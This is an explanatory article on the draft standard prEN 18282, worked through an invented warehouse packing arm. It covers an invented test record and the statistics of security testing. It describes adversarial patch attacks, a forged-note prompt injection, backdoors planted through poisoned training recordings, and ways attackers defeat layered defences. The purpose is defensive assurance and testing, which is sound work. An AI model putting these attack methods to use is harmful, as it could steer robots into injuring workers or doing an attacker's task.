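The main clauses of prEN 18282 follow the order in which a maker would work. The last column applies each step to the packing arm and is not part of the draft.

| Step | What the maker does | Packing arm |
|---|---|---|
| Circumstances | Describes where the system works and what needs protection | Strangers' parcels pass under two cameras, and the policy server is on the warehouse Wi-Fi |
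| Vulnerabilities | Identifies AI-specific weaknesses | The policy reacts to printed patterns that have nothing to do with the box |
| Threats | Identifies attacks that could use them | A sender sticks a patch on a parcel |
| Risks | Determines which risks matter and which to accept | Misplaced boxes are likely but cheap, an injury is unlikely but serious |
| Measures | Selects and implements protection | A check of the image against the joint sensors, and a speed cap |
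| Tests | Attacks the system and compares the results with acceptance criteria | Testers put printed patches on parcels and count the failures |
| Documents | Records every step and writes instructions for the user | A security file, and a page in the manual for the warehouse |

The clauses on vulnerabilities and threats each have a heading that links it to the other steps. A reader of a finished file should therefore be able to trace the speed cap back to the attack that justifies it.

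The clause on measures takes up about 12 of the draft's 55 or so pages. It treats each of the five problems in Article 15(5) separately and has five headings for each: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. Against a printed patch, the maker of the packing arm could use them as follows:

- **Prevent:** retrain the policy on patched images.
- **Detect:** compare the camera image with the joint sensors.
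- **Respond:** stop the arm and call a worker.
- **Resolve:** remove the parcel and correct the policy.
- **Control:** cap the arm's speed, so that a wrong movement does less harm.

The definition of "detect" also covers attempted attacks and checks during training, such as a filter for malicious recordings. "Control" means limiting or containing the consequences of an attack over time so that the system can keep working at an acceptable risk. A safety filter between the policy and the motors fits that definition well because it limits the consequences of the policy's errors without preventing them.

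Other definitions in the draft settle points that the AI Act leaves open. The draft describes "model flaws" as weaknesses in a model's design, architecture, configuration or implementation that someone exploits. A forged note from a "safety officer" is an example of "indirect prompt injection", in which an attacker embeds instructions in data that the system later processes. The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a small perturbation, which does not fit a conspicuous sticker well. The broader term "model evasion" still covers the sticker, because it includes any attack that alters correct behaviour on particular inputs.

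The draft's largest limit is that it leaves conventional cybersecurity, including the security of the computers and networks on which a model runs, to other standards. The LeRobot flaw, which let strangers run programs on a policy server through ordinary network messages, would mostly fall outside its scope. The draft does define code hidden inside a model file, which it calls a "model deserialization attack". A maker that relied on prEN 18282 alone could therefore document the risk of malicious model files carefully but fail to address an open network port on the same system.

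Under the draft's introduction, a maker can also use an alternative where a technique is "not reasonably attainable" and justify it in the technical documentation. The draft does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks, because nobody can eliminate every risk. Both concessions are sensible, given how partial the published defences are, but they rely heavily on the maker's own reasoning.

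How much the draft will constrain that reasoning depends on its acceptance criteria. According to its scope, the draft provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate. But the "Acceptance criteria" clause shares a single page with parts of four other clauses, so it can hardly set a failure rate for each type of attack and robot. The maker will probably have to choose most of the numbers.

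### A specimen record for the packing arm

The record below is invented, including the arm, its test results and the people responsible for it. The draft does not prescribe this layout. The record covers one version of the policy, which the maker identifies by the fingerprint of its weights.

| Invented example | Adversarial input | Runtime compromise | Model tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected part | The policy, through the overhead and wrist cameras | The policy server and the channel that carries its movements to the arm | The policy's weights, through the training recordings |
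| Conditions | A sender practises on the public model from which the maker built the policy, then sticks a patch on a parcel | An intruder has a device on the warehouse Wi-Fi | A contractor adds recordings that pair a trigger object with a wrong task, and the maker trains on them |
| Possible harm | Dropped or misplaced boxes, or a movement towards a packer | Any movement the motor controller allows, and theft of images, passwords and weights | The arm carries out the contractor's task whenever the object is in view |
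| Measures | Check of the image against the joint sensors; stop and call a worker; speed cap; laser scanner | Certificates for server and robot; message formats that cannot run code; speed cap in the motor controller; separately wired emergency stop | Filter on the recordings; record of where each dataset came from; signature check at start-up |
| Test | 60 trials, each with a new patch: 7 boxes dropped or misplaced, no movement into the packer's area. 60 trials without a patch: 2 boxes dropped or misplaced | 14 types of message, each sent without a certificate: all refused. 20 commands above the speed cap: all reduced | 299 runs, each with a different unfamiliar object on the table: the arm never went for the object |
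| Residual risk | Handling errors with up to 21% of such patches, accepted because staff scan every crate. Movement into the packer's area with up to 4.9%, accepted while the scanner works | An intruder with a genuine certificate, an undiscovered flaw, or a slow wrong movement. No estimate | A trigger that was not among the 299 objects. No estimate |
| Owner | The maker's head of robot safety | The warehouse's IT manager | The maker's head of model training |
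| Reopened by | A new policy version, a moved camera, a new published attack on the public model, or a run of unexplained errors | A new CVE entry for a component in the arm, a change to the network, or an unknown device on it | New training data, a failed signature check, or news that a dataset supplier was compromised |

The runtime entry belongs in the same file, even though most of it lies outside prEN 18282, because an intruder on the server can undo the measures in the other two entries. For an arm sold from December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act's risk assessment would cover the runtime entry. The adversarial-input and tampering entries may be voluntary, since the packing policy is probably not high-risk under the AI Act, but the draft's introduction allows makers to apply the standard to systems that are not high-risk.

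Each entry's owner is someone who can act on it. The warehouse's IT manager can block a device on the Wi-Fi but cannot retrain a policy, and the maker's head of model training has no access to the warehouse network. If an entry had no owner, probably nobody would reopen it after an event such as a camera being moved, because the person who moves the camera has no reason to think of printed patches.

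The reopening events matter more for a learned policy than for ordinary software, because a routine update from the maker replaces the weights, and every trial count in the record comes from tests of the old weights. The draft's clause on testing has a heading for "life cycle triggers", which suggests that certain changes will require new tests.

### What a clean test shows

In the adversarial-input trials, no patch moved the arm into the packer's area. That does not make the true rate zero. Suppose a patch succeeds with probability $p$, independently in each trial. The chance that $n$ trials all fail is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound $p_u$ is the rate at which a completely clean result would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

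$$(1-p_u)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p_u=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

For 60 trials, $p_u$ is about 4.9 per cent. To bring it down to 1 per cent, the tester solves the same equation for $n$:

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-0.01)}\approx 298.1$$

The tester therefore needs 299 trials with no successes. For larger tests, dividing three by the number of trials gives a quick approximation.

| Trials, all without success | Upper bound on the success rate | Chance that at least one of 20 attacks succeeds at that rate | Testing time at two minutes a trial |
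|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 95% | 40 minutes |
| 60 | 4.9% | 63% | 2 hours |
| 299 | 1.0% | 18% | 10 hours |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 2% | 100 hours |

The third column matters because an attacker can send more than one parcel, so even a low success rate per attempt can give a good chance of succeeding at least once. The last column shows why published tests on real arms are so small.

If one attack succeeds, the tester needs many more trials, 473 in total, to support the same 1 per cent bound. The tester should therefore fix the number of trials in advance. A tester who keeps going until the figure looks good, or who discards a failed series and starts again, cannot claim the bound.

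The invented handling errors illustrate a case in which some attacks work. The arm made seven errors in 60 trials with a patch, a rate of 12 per cent with an upper bound of about 21 per cent. It also made two errors without a patch, so the effect of the patches is uncertain. If they had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap this large, in this direction, about 8 per cent of the time. The published results for real arms are worse. With the joint-sensor check that Wang, Xu and Li tested, 4 of 20 attacked runs still failed, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 40 per cent.

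The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the testers had printed only six patches and used each one ten times, the 60 trials would not be independent, because a patch that fails once will probably fail again. If each patch either always works or never does, the 60 trials are equivalent to only six independent ones, and the upper bound on the share of patches that work rises from 4.9 to 39 per cent.

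### Why the bound covers only the attacks tried

The formula treats the trials as random draws from a population of attacks. In the invented test, that population is patches that the testers made using the public model, printed on ordinary paper and placed on parcels under warehouse lighting, so the 4.9 per cent applies only to patches of that sort. An attacker does not choose at random and will look for the kind of attack that the test left out.

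In simulated patch attacks on π0, the failure rate was 14 per cent with patches made on a different model and 79 per cent with patches made on π0 itself. A maker that ran only the first kind of test could have accurately reported a low rate. The meaning of such percentages is unclear unless the record also states what the attacker was assumed to know. prEN 18282 has a heading for these "attacker knowledge assumptions".

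The same problem is more serious in the tampering entry. Its 299 clean runs support the claim that fewer than 1 per cent of unfamiliar objects, chosen as the testers chose them, attract the arm. But a contractor who plants a backdoor needs only one object to trigger it, and such a sample will almost certainly miss that object. The record therefore gives no estimate of this residual risk, although "under 1 per cent" would look more reassuring.

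For the runtime entry, testers learn almost nothing by repeating a message, because the server's code gives the same result each time. If it refuses a message without a certificate once, it will refuse the same message 60 times. Testers learn more by sending each type of message once, so the record counts types. A single successful attack would be recorded as a flaw to repair rather than as a success rate.

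### Combining two defences

Makers often add a second defence and multiply the miss rates. Suppose a patch detector misses 10 per cent of attacks and the joint-sensor check also misses 10 per cent. Multiplying gives 1 per cent, but the correct calculation is

$$P(\text{both miss})=P(\text{detector misses})\times P(\text{sensor check misses}\mid\text{detector missed})$$

The last term is the sensor check's miss rate on attacks that the detector missed. It equals 10 per cent only if the two defences fail independently. If small patches that change how the policy sees the box, but not how it sees the arm, tend to get past both, the last term might be 60 per cent and the combined miss rate 6 per cent. If every patch that gets past the detector also gets past the sensor check, the combined rate stays at 10 per cent, the same as with the detector alone.

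Attackers can push the defences towards that worst case by designing a patch that evades both. Shared equipment has the same effect, since two checks that run on the policy server fail together when an intruder takes it over. A camera check is better paired with a laser scanner that has its own processor, though a power failure or a careless technician could still disable both.

The remedy is to attack the complete arm with both defences running and count the attacks that succeed. If two defences each pass 60 trials without a miss, the upper bound on each one's miss rate is 4.9 per cent. Multiplying those bounds gives 0.24 per cent, but supporting that figure directly would take about 1,260 trials of the combined system without a miss, about ten times as many as the testers ran.

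### The DEF CON 34 robot-security contest

The draft includes a heading for "composite and red-team testing", in which testers would act as attackers against a whole system. VicOne ran a public example of this kind of attack on robot systems at the hacker conference DEF CON 34 in August 2026. It was a capture-the-flag contest, in which teams compete to break into prepared systems. According to VicOne (2026), the challenges covered AI models, perception, cloud services and programming interfaces, communications between robot components, and embedded systems.

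Sixteen teams took part and recorded 25 successful solutions, which may include several teams' solutions to the same challenge. At least one team solved each core challenge except one, which combined cryptography with firmware flaws.

These figures are not attack success rates, because VicOne does not give the number of challenges or attempts, and organisers of such contests usually build in a weakness for the teams to find. The unsolved challenge is poor evidence of a strong defence. Even if all 16 teams tried it seriously, the upper bound on a comparable team's chance of success would be 17 per cent, and that bound would not apply to a team with a month instead of a conference weekend.

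The contest is better evidence for a qualitative point, that people can change a robot's behaviour through several of its layers. VicOne draws the same conclusion and argues that robot makers should test whole systems. It has a commercial interest in that argument because it sells Radeis, a product for such testing, but the conclusion is consistent with Laflamme's attacks on the G1.

VicOne used the teams' successful and failed attempts to refine attack scenarios for a free extension to Isaac Sim, NVIDIA's robot simulator. The scenarios include manipulated images, hijacked commands and poisoned policies, which closely match the three columns of the specimen record. Developers load a model of their own robot and task, apply a scenario and observe whether the robot strays from its intended task or exceeds its limits. The Robot Report's *VicOne releases free NVIDIA Isaac Sim cybersecurity extension*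 (2026) adds that the DEF CON activities included two small physical robots, Reachy Mini and LeKiwi, but neither account specifies which contest challenges ran on hardware.

Simulation appeals to the packing arm's maker mainly because it allows many more trials. A computer can run 2,995 attacks overnight and repeat them after each update, whereas a person resetting boxes would need about 100 hours. However, the resulting bound applies only to the simulated arm, and the patch from Wang, Han and colleagues worked less than half as often on a real arm as in simulation. A real arm can also be more vulnerable than the simulated one, for example when its camera picks up glare that the simulator leaves out. The maker could use simulation to find the most damaging attacks and then use its limited physical trials to test those.

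### What the file proves

A complete file proves which attacks the maker had considered by a certain date, which measures it had chosen against them, and who had accepted the remaining risk on its behalf. If the file also contains the fingerprint of the weights, the patches and the test procedure, an authority can repeat the trials on the same model and catch a false result. The reopening events let an investigator check whether the maker responded to a warning. After an accident, that may be the most valuable part, because it distinguishes a risk the maker accepted from one nobody considered.

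The file cannot prove that the list of attacks is complete. A maker that has never heard of *State Backdoor*, an attack triggered by a particular state of the robot, will not test for it, but its file will look as complete as one from a maker that has tested for it. The file also cannot prove that the arm in the warehouse matches the arm in the test. An installer may have moved a camera, opened a port for remote support or switched off a check that stopped the line too often.

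The maker pays for the tests, chooses the adversarial patches and wants to sell the arm. Attacks that are never tried cannot succeed, so a lazy test makes the arm look more secure than a thorough one would. Having an outside tester choose the attacks reduces this problem. So does requiring testers to first defeat the arm with its defences switched off, because if their patches cannot mislead the unprotected policy, a clean result with the defences on is no evidence that the defences work.

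The main danger is that readers of the file will think its figures are more precise than they are. The 4.9 per cent figure in the invented record comes from a formula, but the decision to accept it depends on a judgment about how many people would post hostile parcels, and the warehouse has no data on that. Writing "no estimate" in two of the three columns is less satisfying than entering numbers there, but it is more accurate.

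### What makers can publish without helping attackers

Makers have a reason to keep a security file private, because an attacker can use it as a guide. But a warehouse comparing two robot arms needs the test results, and other makers could use them to avoid the same mistakes. The maker can resolve most of this conflict by separating the description of a weakness from the materials that exploit it.

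| Part of the file | Who should have it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Type of attack, affected part and policy version | Everyone | Research papers already describe these attacks |
| Number of trials, successes and what the testers knew about the system | Everyone | Buyers cannot compare products without them |
| Types of measures, and what users should do | Everyone | Users need the advice to protect themselves |
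| Working patches, alarm thresholds and calibration data | The maker, its testers and the authorities | An attacker could use them directly |
| Network plan and list of certificate holders | The warehouse and its contractors | They help only people who work on that site, or break into it |
| An ordinary flaw with no fix yet | The finder, the maker and affected customers, until a fix or an agreed date | Publication would expose every owner at once |

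Some defences weaken more than others when attackers know about them. A maker can measure this by running the attacks twice, once with testers who know nothing about the defence and once with testers who have its full description. RoboGuard lost only about three percentage points when attackers could see its constraints and map, so a maker could publish a description of such a defence with little loss of protection. But Bao and colleagues' attack on safety filters requires the filter's settings, so a maker that uses such a filter should keep the exact values out of its public documents and plan for attackers discovering them anyway.

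Makers with custom models have a stronger argument for secrecy than makers that adapted a public model, which attackers can already study. In both cases, publishing a count such as "7 of 60" reveals little to attackers, who can test a patch by sending a few parcels. A buyer would have to set up a laboratory to do the same test.

The usual compromise for ordinary flaws is to delay publication until a repair is ready. This works badly for weaknesses in learned models, because a complete repair may never come and the maker would then publish nothing. The maker can instead release the success counts with the manual and list measures the warehouse can take immediately, such as scanning every crate and keeping people out of the arm's reach while it handles parcels from unknown senders.
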